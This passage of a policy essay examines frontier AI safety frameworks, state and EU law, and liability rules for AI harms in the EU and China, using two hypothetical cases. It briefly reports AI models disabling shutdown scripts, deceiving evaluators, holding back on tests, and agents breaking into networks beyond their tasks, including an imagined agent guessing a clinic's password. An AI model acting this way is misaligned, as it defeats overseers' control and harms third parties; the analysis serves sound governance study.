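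To prevent misuse, Google may monitor accounts, verify users, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and pay outsiders who find ways round the safeguards. Staff then write a safety case, which *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes as a detailed analysis of how the company has reduced the risks to manageable levels.

Google's internal reviewers must not approve an outside release if the safeguards against misuse aren't good enough. The company may still use the model internally and keep developing it. It may also accept weaker security for the weights if other companies apply the same level of security to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It can also treat a rival's poorly protected model as evidence that its own release would add little risk, so one careless company can lower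 the standard for the others.

The cyber threshold therefore has all four parts of an if-then commitment, but each depends on Google's judgement. The framework gives no score for the alert threshold and no figure for acceptable risk. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, describes the update as an improvement but criticises the "thin" governance section and limited external accountability. The exemption for internal use also looks risky after the summer of 2026, when models broke into real companies during tests. Google's separate threshold for models that might evade oversight does cover high-risk internal use, but a model could be good at hacking without reaching that threshold.

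METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, written for an imaginary developer, sets a more precise threshold, which a model reaches when it can solve hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, and do so half the time. Before developing such a model, the developer must have security that keeps out most thieves. Before releasing it, the developer must check the identity of anyone who wants its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not be sufficient, but an outsider could at least repeat the test and dispute the result.

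### What the law can compel

California's SB 53 gives company frameworks some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets its capability thresholds, applies safeguards, secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

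California can therefore penalise a company for breaking the commitments in its published framework, but it can't tell the company what to commit to. A framework with high thresholds and vague safeguards is easier to comply with than a strict one, so the duty to comply gives a company some reason to promise less. Publication works against this, since customers, journalists and rivals can compare the frameworks.

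New York and Illinois have laws similar to California's, and the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) compares the three states. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by forbidding a developer to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's later agreement with legislators removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's.

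The EU Code requires more detail from companies that sign it. The framework must describe the safeguards required at each capability tier and estimate when the company's models will reach higher tiers. The company must also give the AI Office a report on each model, including test results and the company's reasons for finding the risk acceptable. The public sees summaries of these documents only where necessary. Whether or not a company signs, the Commission can require it to add safeguards or withdraw a model from the EU market. The Commission has no similar power over a model that a company trains and uses only in California.

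These laws apply to particular documents, and a company may have several. Anthropic addresses its legal duties through documents that include a Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy contained Anthropic's best-known promise, but a promise that appears only in that policy might not bind the company under SB 53.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

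Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the original policy, this meant the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed that commitment.

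The company said that some of the policy had worked. To meet its own standard for biological and chemical weapons, it had built classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. But it had found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such a study finished.

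Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the results were ambiguous and persuaded few of them. It also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. RAND says its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

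Competition also played a part. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, reasoning that if Anthropic couldn't keep such a promise, other companies were unlikely to.

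Ambiguous tests are a weak reason for dropping the pause, because Anthropic had already handled ambiguity by adding safeguards whenever it couldn't rule a danger out, and it could have kept doing so. The impossibility of meeting the highest security standard isn't a sufficient reason either. A company can always keep a promise to pause, though it may be unable to do so and keep up with its rivals. Competition is the strongest argument, and a serious one, because a pause by the most careful company could leave less careful ones in the lead. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a commitment that lapses when rivals don't match it protects the public much less than the original wording suggested.

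Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Google's framework similarly recommends very strong security for models that could automate AI research, but says the whole field must adopt it. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, with outside review in some circumstances.

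One of Anthropic's goals, set in February, was to find ways round its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, almost three months early. This is evidence that a public target can speed up safety work, though not much evidence of whether the company would give up a release if a target proved harder to meet.

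### A threshold met in November

Anthropic soon had to apply the new policy to a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company reaches this threshold if AI helps double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have before. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors in a filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

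Whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in the summer is disputed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. By METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

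Meeting the threshold doesn't require a pause under the policy, though a reader who remembered the 2023 policy might have expected one. Anthropic plans to record all critical development work, use AI to search the records for threats from staff or from AI systems, and do more ambitious research on security. These measures are sensible for a company that warns it may stop understanding how its own research works.

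*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and began moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve future ones.

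Anthropic gives something up by taking these steps, which makes them more credible than a statement of intent. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls them experiments, and they are voluntary, so the company could end them.

### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI provided the clearest example of a company holding back a model it had planned to release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

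The decision shows that internal tests can stop a release even in a close race, but an if-then commitment may not have been the reason this one was stopped. The reported problem was how the model behaved, while most company thresholds concern what a model can do, and outsiders don't know what score would have been good enough. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision set it back by weeks rather than a whole generation of models. A developer with less money or further behind its rivals might have found even that delay hard to accept.

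### Proposals to make the conditions binding

By mid-2026 some of the companies were asking for stronger rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* concluded that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient", and its June framework proposed that governments be able to block or deter dangerous releases. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five principles. The technology writer Michael Parekh summarizes each of them in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) followed in December.

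| | Anthropic, June | Amodei, November | Microsoft, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, reviewed by an independent evaluator | Government or licensed third parties, with outside evaluators inside each company | The developer, third parties and, for the most advanced models, government |
| What government could stop | Releases, after one of four listed violations | Releases and internal training | Release of the most advanced models before government tests, with further limits as risk grows |
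| AI that improves AI | One of four risks to test for | A wait of 60 to 90 days | Limits that tighten as autonomy, capability and risk increase |

Three of the four violations in Anthropic's June framework are procedural: the developer hasn't published the required reports, the evaluator isn't independent or qualified, or the evaluator had too little time or access. The fourth occurs when the developer or the evaluator finds that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. An agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

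Anthropic also offers legislators ways to restrain the agency. They could require it to go to court for each remedy, with temporary orders for imminent dangers, and could also bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk. The second restriction would make the law more predictable, but if the developer and its evaluator both underestimated the Case B agent's risk, officials with secret intelligence showing a higher risk could not act on it.

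Amodei's outline goes further because it covers training and internal use, where several of the worst incidents of 2026 began. A company would have to assess the risks each time it started training a frontier model or using one internally. Capability thresholds would then block models whose safety and security hadn't improved to match their abilities. The wait of 60 to 90 days would apply before a much more capable model helped build the next one, giving people time to find a flaw before the flaw could affect the next model.

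The wait might slow progress only a little. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much it would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and Anthropic's 14-day version by 37, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had written in September could greatly reduce the risk. These results depend on one uncertain forecast, but the reasoning is plausible. It suggests judging the wait more by what evaluators can find in 60 days than by the time it adds.

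Microsoft's proposal comes closest to an if-then commitment by the state. Legislators would give officials powers before anyone knew which abilities would call for them. Officials would start by asking for information and tests, then impose safeguards and conditions on release, and if necessary restrict access to computing power. Passing such a law early avoids a long debate in the middle of a crisis. But legislators would have to grant strong powers for dangers they can't yet describe, so the law would need a clear test for moving from one measure to the next. The paper's summary offers more a principle than a test, saying that external scrutiny should increase as risk grows.

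### The regulatory capture objection

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Large AI developers can afford evaluators, lawyers and secure data centres. If the law required all of these, a new competitor might never reach the frontier and challenge the established companies.

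The proposals partly address this by limiting which companies they cover. Anthropic's June framework would exempt small developers, and Amodei's plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier. A waiting period also slows a leading company more than one that is still catching up, so a company seeking protection from rivals would probably not choose a rule that delays its own best model first.

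That reply works for small companies but not for a challenger such as the developer in Case B, whose research spending would bring it under Anthropic's framework. It would face the same duties as companies with much higher revenue while trying to overtake them. Capture can also happen later, when officials write the detailed standards. Microsoft wants governments to keep authority over the requirements but build on existing industry practice and involve industry experts from the start. This would save time, but officials could easily adopt tests that the largest companies already pass.

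Legislators can reduce this danger while keeping binding rules. They could pay for evaluators from a common fund, as Anthropic suggests, and assign them to companies at random so that no company can choose a lenient one. They could also provide free government testing to challengers. The companies' motives may well be mixed, but a rule can prevent the theft of dangerous weights no matter who proposed it. Sacks's objection is a good reason to check who wrote each requirement, but not to let the Case B developer waive its own requirements.

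### China's framework for agents

TC260's Framework 3.0 has a separate appendix on managing the risks of agents. Its main text divides those risks into four groups. An agent may misuse its identity or permissions, misunderstand its task or stray from it, call a tool that someone has tampered with, or store memories that are false, corrupted or open to theft. The document also cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script so they could keep working.

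The developer in Case B could give each copy of the agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, check tools before the agent uses them, and delete memories the agent no longer needs. Microsoft recommends similar controls, including a named owner for every agent and a "safety brake" outside the model that can pause or stop the agent.

These dangers don't require frontier capabilities. Even a modestly capable agent can misuse a password, so the developer should have these controls in place from the first release, whatever the capability tests show. The controls also limit the damage if the tests miss something. Because Framework 3.0 grades risk partly by scenario, a simple agent in a hospital could need stronger controls than a more capable one in a laboratory. However, the framework is voluntary, so it can't force a developer to stop.

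### An if-then rule for Case B

Suppose the developer writes the following rule about break-ins before it trains the agent. All the figures are illustrative.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Ability | The agent can break into the network of a mid-sized company without expert help |
| Test | The agent attacks 20 unfamiliar practice networks, with good tools, no safeguards and no connection to the outside world. Testers repeat this each time training compute doubles and after every later round of training |
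| Alert | 4 successes out of 20 |
| Threshold | 10 successes out of 20 |
| Safeguards | Before training: storage for the weights that can withstand organised criminals and dishonest staff. Between alert and threshold: identity checks on customers, a monitor that blocks attacks on outside systems, and a stop control that outside testers have failed to defeat |
| If they aren't ready | The developer stops training at the threshold, locks the latest copy, allows only safety tests on it and releases nothing. An outside body must approve any exception |

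Secure storage has to come first because it takes longer to build than the agent takes to train. An alert during training would leave at most four months to build it. A developer can wait for an alert before starting a safeguard only if it can finish the safeguard before the agent reaches the threshold, so work on slower safeguards has to start based on a forecast.

The alert also helps catch capable agents that score low by chance. An agent that truly succeeds half the time has a 41% chance of scoring below 10 on 20 independent attempts, so the threshold alone would often miss it. It has only about a 1 in 800 chance of scoring below 4 and avoiding the alert as well.

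This protection fails if the test underestimates the agent's ability. Suppose the testers use poor tools, or the agent recognises the test and holds back, so that it succeeds in 10% of attempts when it could manage 50%. It then has an 87% chance of scoring below 4. If it did, the developer would continue training, build none of the later safeguards and release an agent that criminals could use at full strength once someone gave it better tools. Repeating the same test wouldn't help much, since each repetition would have the same flaw. A separate team with its own tools might find the ability that the first test missed, and the developer could reduce the danger further by building the customer safeguards even without an alert.

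The rule can also fail when the test works. Suppose the agent scores 12 and the monitor needs another nine months of work. At $2 billion a year, the developer would spend $1.5 billion on research in that time without earning anything from the agent, while a rival prepared a similar release. The developer's directors might decide that the threshold had always been too cautious and raise it to 15. SB 53 wouldn't stop them, because the agent's 6 × 10^25 operations put it below California's compute threshold. If the developer had signed the EU Code, it would have to justify the change to the AI Office.

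The developer can make such a change harder by deciding in advance that loosening the rule requires a 90-day wait and a published outside review, while tightening it can take effect at once. But the same directors could also repeal the delay, unless a contract or law gave someone outside the company the right to enforce it.

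## Assigning responsibility for weak and strong AI

Liability law already gives outsiders whom the agent hurts in Case B an enforceable right to sue the developer. They can't use this right to stop a release, but the prospect of paying damages might persuade the directors not to change their threshold. The strength of that deterrent depends largely on whether a victim must prove that the directors were careless.

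### Fault and strict liability

Under fault liability, a victim has to prove that she suffered damage, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the resulting loss. In Case A, the weekly check of the slow queue would cost $60,000 a year and catch 30 misplaced claims. If each three-month delay costs a household $3,000, the check would prevent $90,000 of harm, and an agency that refused to pay for it would be careless. If each delay costs $1,500, the check prevents only $45,000 of harm. The agency would then not be at fault for skipping it, and the 30 households would bear their own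 losses.

Strict liability makes the defendant pay even if it was careful. For products, the victim usually still has to prove a defect, so a maker doesn't pay for every accident involving its product. Some laws instead presume fault, so the defendant loses unless it proves that it took care.

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most when a system does something its developer did not foresee. In Hand's formula for negligence, P is the probability of harm that a reasonable developer would have estimated beforehand. If no reasonable developer would have expected the behaviour, P is close to zero, no precaution was worth its cost, and the victim gets nothing. Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm caused by a defect even if the behaviour surprised everyone, so it has a reason to look for dangers it doesn't yet know about. But it can't guard against dangers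 that nobody has the means to discover, and for those strict liability mainly raises prices or keeps products off the market.

### The EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive covers software, and its preamble specifically mentions AI systems. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

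A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court judging this must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. Under the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The developer in Case B would therefore have a poor defence if it argued that it never instructed the system to act as it did.

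The development-risk defence is a stronger one. A manufacturer escapes liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover while the product was under its control. The standard is what anyone could have known, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. Member states may exclude the defence. Before the summer of 2026, a developer might have argued that nobody knew an agent would break into a stranger's network during an ordinary task. That argument would be very hard to make now that several companies have reported such break-ins during tests.

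The directive also helps victims with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

Its main limit is the kind of damage it covers. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data they didn't use for work. Companies can't claim, and purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't count by themselves. That excludes most of what could go wrong in Case A.

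In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive for claims like these, the AI Liability Directive, which would have kept fault as the basis for liability but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Victims whom the product rules don't cover therefore depend on national law, which varies by country.

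### The Chinese court's Opinion

China has no general AI statute, and its courts had been deciding AI disputes with little common guidance. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court (2026) published its 24-article *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law*. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Opinions create no new law but carry considerable weight with judges. The court could have issued a formal judicial interpretation instead. According to the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress* (2026), interpretations are slow to draft because the court intends them to last.

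Article 3 makes fault the rule unless a statute provides for presumed fault or strict liability. It lists what a judge should consider:

- the setting in which someone used the AI, its autonomy and transparency, and how far its risks could reach
- what the developer and provider did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible
- how well the user could foresee and control the harm.

The article doesn't explain how each factor affects responsibility. High autonomy might mean that the developer should have taken more care, or that the user could not have controlled the result. In the commentary *Fastening AI's "Seat Belt" Through the Courts* (2026), Fang Jianzhong mostly praises the document but complains that its standard for fault is still hard to apply.

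For AI built into a physical product, such as a self-driving car, the court applies product liability. Sun Haoliang, in *Translating the Rules* (2026), lists the factors for judging a defect, including the product's purpose, its capacity to learn and how much control the user has. The provider of generative AI is liable only for fault, even in medicine or finance, where it owes a higher standard of care. Sun explains that the rules differ because a car can injure someone directly, while generative AI mainly produces information.

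A Hangzhou case from before the Opinion shows how a fault test works for software. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus inaccurately. When he objected, it insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Zhejiang Rule of Law Daily (2026) reports that when he later showed it the university's own admissions information, it admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue. He sued for 9,999 yuan.

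The court held that an AI has no civil legal status and can't make a binding promise for itself or the company. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), the court then judged whether the company had been careless by asking whether it had strictly reviewed illegal content, clearly warned users about the tool's limits and taken practical steps to make the tool more accurate. The company had done all three, so the user lost. Another Chinese court held a provider liable after its AI invented a criminal charge, so fault liability isn't a general exemption for chatbots.

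Article 7 makes a provider liable for generated content that damages someone's reputation or privacy if the provider fails to act promptly after the victim notifies it. Jiang Peishan's *Technology Is Not an "Exemption Card"* (2026), published in the court's own newspaper, reports that judges may also hold a provider liable without notice if it ignored an obvious violation. A notice rule makes sense when a chatbot may repeat a false statement, but it does little for a company whose network an AI agent has already shut down.

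Strict liability for physical products also has gaps. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, describe a Jiangsu case about an automatic braking system that couldn't detect certain objects. The court found no defect because the manual had clearly warned buyers about this. Such a warning may be fair to the driver, but a pedestrian won't have read it. The developer of a general-purpose agent could likewise write many such warnings, but strangers affected by the agent would not see them.

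The court wanted to avoid discouraging a young industry, and fault-based liability burdens developers less than strict liability does. According to People's Court Daily's *People-Centred, AI for Good* (2026), a judge may also excuse someone who supplies open-source code free of charge and has disclosed its functions and safety risks. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, defends such an exemption for fully open, non-commercial systems but concedes that openness may make misuse more likely. Wu would balance fault liability with transparency duties and rules on disclosing evidence. The Opinion partly provides this balance, since a judge may accept a victim's account if the company withholds electronic records without good reason.

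The weak point is the distinction between software and physical products. People injured when an AI agent with no body interferes with a power grid or a hospital would probably have to prove fault, while someone hit by a delivery robot would not. *Updating the Legislation on AI Product Liability*, an article on reforming China's statutes, argues that tangibility should not decide what counts as an AI product. The EU has already adopted this view, which is the better one for Case B.

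### Electronic persons

Long before these rules, lawyers tried to decide who would be responsible for machines far more independent than those of the time. On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics by 396 votes to 123. It asked the Commission to consider several options, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last option was to create a legal status for robots "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated could become "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause.

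The Parliament's resolution granted robots nothing and did not bind the Commission, but the phrase drew far more attention than the insurance. In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter to the Commission opposing the idea, which they said overestimated what robots could do and relied too much on science fiction.

Their legal argument considered three models for a robot's status. If the status resembled a human being's, the robot would acquire rights such as dignity and pay, which would conflict with human rights. If it resembled a company's, people would have to represent and direct the robot. A trust would also need a human manager. The company objection is the strongest, because once the law has identified the people in charge of a robot, it could simply make them pay. The Parliament changed course in October 2020, when it proposed new liability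 rules and stated that AI systems need no legal personality.

### The Chinese debate on punishing strong AI

Liu Xianquan, a criminal law professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, argued in a series of articles from 2018, including *Criminal Risks and Criminal Law Responses in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, that a strong AI could itself commit a crime. He treated a robot acting within its program as a tool, and held its designer or user responsible for the result. But he thought a strong AI might develop its own consciousness and will and act outside its program. It would then be able to understand and control its conduct, as criminal law requires of a defendant.

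Liu Xianquan pointed out that Chinese law already punishes companies, so a defendant need not be alive. He proposed penalties suited to a machine: deleting its data, changing its program or destroying it. His reasoning also rests on fairness. If a robot really chose to commit a crime that its designer could not have foreseen, punishing the designer would be punishing someone who had done nothing wrong.

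Liu Yanhong, then at Southeast University in Nanjing, criticized this kind of work in *A Critique of Anti-Intellectualism in AI Legal Research* (2019). She argued that scholars were attaching the word "AI" to ordinary legal topics and inventing problems. In her view, AI had not challenged the foundations of law, and the task was to apply familiar rules in new settings.

The company analogy is weaker than it looks. A fine on a company affects its owners and managers, who can change how the company behaves. Reprogramming a robot also changes its behaviour, but so does repairing a faulty lift, and nobody calls that punishment. Reprogramming is punishment only if the machine can understand it or suffer from it, so the argument depends on Searle's question of whether a machine can have a mind. Liu Xianquan could reply that he meant only machines with minds, but courts would then need a way to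 identify them, and no reliable test exists.

### Would personhood help?

The best argument for making AI answerable comes from the "responsibility gap", which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in a 2004 article of that name. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person controls it. If a machine learns from experience and neither of them can predict what it will do, it seems unfair to blame them but also wrong to blame no one.

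Strict liability closes much of this gap because it can require a company to pay compensation even when the company isn't to blame. A victim may still want someone to be guilty when nobody is, as in many accidents that don't involve AI. A developer's inability to predict what its agent will do isn't always an excuse, because the developer may have known this when it chose to release the agent.

Personhood could also make victims worse off. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. Suppose the law made each copy of the Case B agent a separate person with a fund of $500,000, and let victims sue only the agent. A break-in that cost $2 million would leave the victim $1.5 million short, while the developer kept its profits. California has ruled out a simpler way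 to avoid liability. Since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

Pope Leo XIV raised a related objection on 30 October 2026. As Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (October 2026), he told AI scientists that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. He also wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to remain under human oversight.

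The philosopher Simon Goldstein takes nearly the opposite view. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), he and the law professor Peter Salib considered future AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. If people can switch such a system off at will, it has a reason to disempower them first, and people who expect this have a reason to strike before it does. Goldstein and Salib argued that both sides would do better if the AI could make contracts, own property and sue for damages, because each would then gain more from peaceful trade than from fighting. Their argument doesn't depend on whether the AI can feel anything.

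The proposal depends on the AI having lasting goals of its own, enough power to make a conflict damaging, and courts that it expects to treat it fairly. The agent in Case B might never meet the first condition, and if it met all three, its developer would have much more urgent problems than a lawsuit. Still, the proposal shows that the Pope's objection applies to some forms of personhood more than others. An AI that owned property would have something to lose in court. The danger comes from holding the AI liable instead of its developer, but if the developer remained liable as well, victims could sue both.

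Some philosophers defend AI rights on the different ground that a system might one day be conscious and have interests that matter morally. This is a serious question, but it has little to do with who pays for damage. Companies have legal personality even though they have no feelings, and newborn babies can't be held liable for anything even though they matter a great deal. If an AI turned out to be able to suffer, legislators could forbid cruelty to it, as they do for animals, and still require its developer to pay for a network it damaged.

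### What the early theories got right and wrong

In 2017 few courts had seen a learning system cause harm that its maker hadn't foreseen, but both the Parliament and Liu Xianquan already recognised that ordinary fault rules might fail in such cases. The Parliament's call for new liability rules helped start the work that led to the revised Product Liability Directive. Liu Yanhong's advice has also proved sound in civil law, where the Supreme People's Court adapted existing rules and gave AI no status of its own.

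These earlier proposals were less accurate about what the machines would be like. The 2017 resolution defined a smart robot as having at least a minor physical support, but the agents that broke into real companies in 2026 had no bodies. Liu Xianquan expected that AI able to act independently would also have a will of its own. The 2026 models took steps that nobody had ordered, but they were pursuing tasks that people had given them, and no one has shown that they had a will of their own. His theory would therefore treat them as tools. The incidents raised the question of how careful a company must be with a tool that can work out for itself how to get into someone else's network, and his theory helps much less with that.

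Alfred Nordmann complains that readers of speculative ethics forget the "if" in its scenarios, and this complaint fits electronic personhood better than most AI topics. Personhood took up much of the debate even though it made sense only if robots developed in a very particular way, while insurance would have been useful however they developed.

### One harm in Case A

Suppose a claimant who writes poor English has been evicted, and the agency's model puts her claim in the slow queue. She waits three months for money and loses a flat she had found. The EU's product liability directive will probably not help her, because her loss is financial and discrimination alone doesn't count as damage. Even if she developed a recognised psychological illness, a model that the agency built for its own use might not qualify, because the directive covers only products supplied or used in the course of a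 commercial activity.

She could sue the agency for carelessness where national law allows such claims against public bodies. The agency knew that its model was much less accurate on claims from people like her, and it could have had caseworkers read those claims. It would answer that she might have waited anyway, since caseworkers also made mistakes. Ranking by hand misplaced 9 urgent claims a year from people who write poor English, and the model misplaces 24. At most 9 of the 24 would have been misplaced by hand, so the chance that the model made the difference is at least

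(24 − 9) ÷ 24 = 62.5%

English courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not, so this would favour her, but judges are often wary of purely statistical proof. A claimant who writes good English couldn't use the argument, because the model makes far fewer mistakes than caseworkers did on claims like his.

Data protection law may be her best route. If the agency broke EU data protection rules, it has to prove that it was not at fault. *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information* (Zhu Xiaofeng, 2026) argues for a similar rule in China for false personal information produced by generative AI, with presumed fault when the defendant processes personal data and ordinary fault otherwise. A wrong urgency score is not quite the same as false personal information, but the reason for shifting the burden of proof applies equally well, because the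 agency holds the model and the files and her only evidence is the late payment.

### One harm in Case B

Suppose a customer asks the Case B agent to obtain a missing document from a private clinic. The clinic doesn't reply, so the agent guesses a password, enters the clinic's network and accidentally locks the records system for two days. The clinic loses $2 million, and a patient suffers a permanent injury because doctors can't look up her allergies.

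In the EU, the patient could sue the developer without proving carelessness. Few people would accept that an agent that breaks into hospitals is as safe as they were entitled to expect, and the development-risk defence would probably fail after the events of 2026. The clinic is a company, so it would have to prove fault under national law, even though the same act harmed both it and the patient. In China, the patient and the clinic would probably both have to prove fault, because the agent is software.

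The customer may share the blame if it ignored a warning or gave the agent more access than the task required. For assisted driving, the Chinese Opinion lets courts divide responsibility between the driver, the maker and the seller. The jurist Shen Weixing explains in CCTV News' *AI Disputes Now Have a "Yardstick"* (2026) that each pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if those shares can't be determined. A court could divide the clinic's $2 million similarly. But unlike a driver, who can watch the road, the customer bought this agent to avoid having to watch its work.

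To prove fault, the clinic's lawyers would start with the developer's records. They might find that the agent had crossed the developer's own threshold for hacking and that the directors had then raised the threshold instead of stopping. Those records would be the clinic's best evidence, because they would show that the developer had foreseen this kind of harm, identified the precaution and decided not to take it.

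## Checking that the framework is followed, and revising it

The records that helped the clinic's lawyers in Case B existed before the agent broke in. Several people at the developer had probably seen that the agent crossed the threshold and that the directors then set it higher. A framework needs someone inside the company whose job is to object at that point, and someone outside who would find out if nobody objected.

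### Four responsibilities inside the company

Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to define who manages their systemic risks. On 28 October 2026 the Commission published a legal analysis of this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), which lists four responsibilities. The developer in Case B could assign them as follows.

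| Responsibility | Main task | Who could hold it | What they do if the agent reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Assess the risks, build the safeguards and handle incidents | Head of research | Stops training and locks the latest copy |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owner and check that the work happens | Chief risk officer | Confirms that the copy is locked and informs the board |
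| Assurance | Examine independently whether the process is adequate | Head of internal audit, with outside auditors | Reruns the test and inspects the records |
| Oversight | Supervise the whole process | Risk committee of the board | Sends any request for an exception to the outside body |

The division works only if different people hold the jobs. A head of research has a launch date to meet and may read a borderline score generously. The Code therefore recommends that the executive in charge of support and monitoring not also run the business activities that create the risk. For the same reason, banks separate the people who take risks from those who check them.

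The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. If the auditors in Case B wanted to rerun the hacking test but every chip was reserved for the next model, they would have to trust the research team's result. A third measure requires the company to promote a healthy risk culture, so that staff take a balanced approach to risk.

The Commission's analysis turns all this into priorities, with a detailed checklist for the four responsibilities. A company must describe in its safety framework how it allocates these responsibilities, and the AI Office can check that description. But a list of job titles doesn't show whether the chief risk officer has ever stopped anything, and the same directors may appoint, pay and dismiss most of the people listed.

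### Ratings of company frameworks

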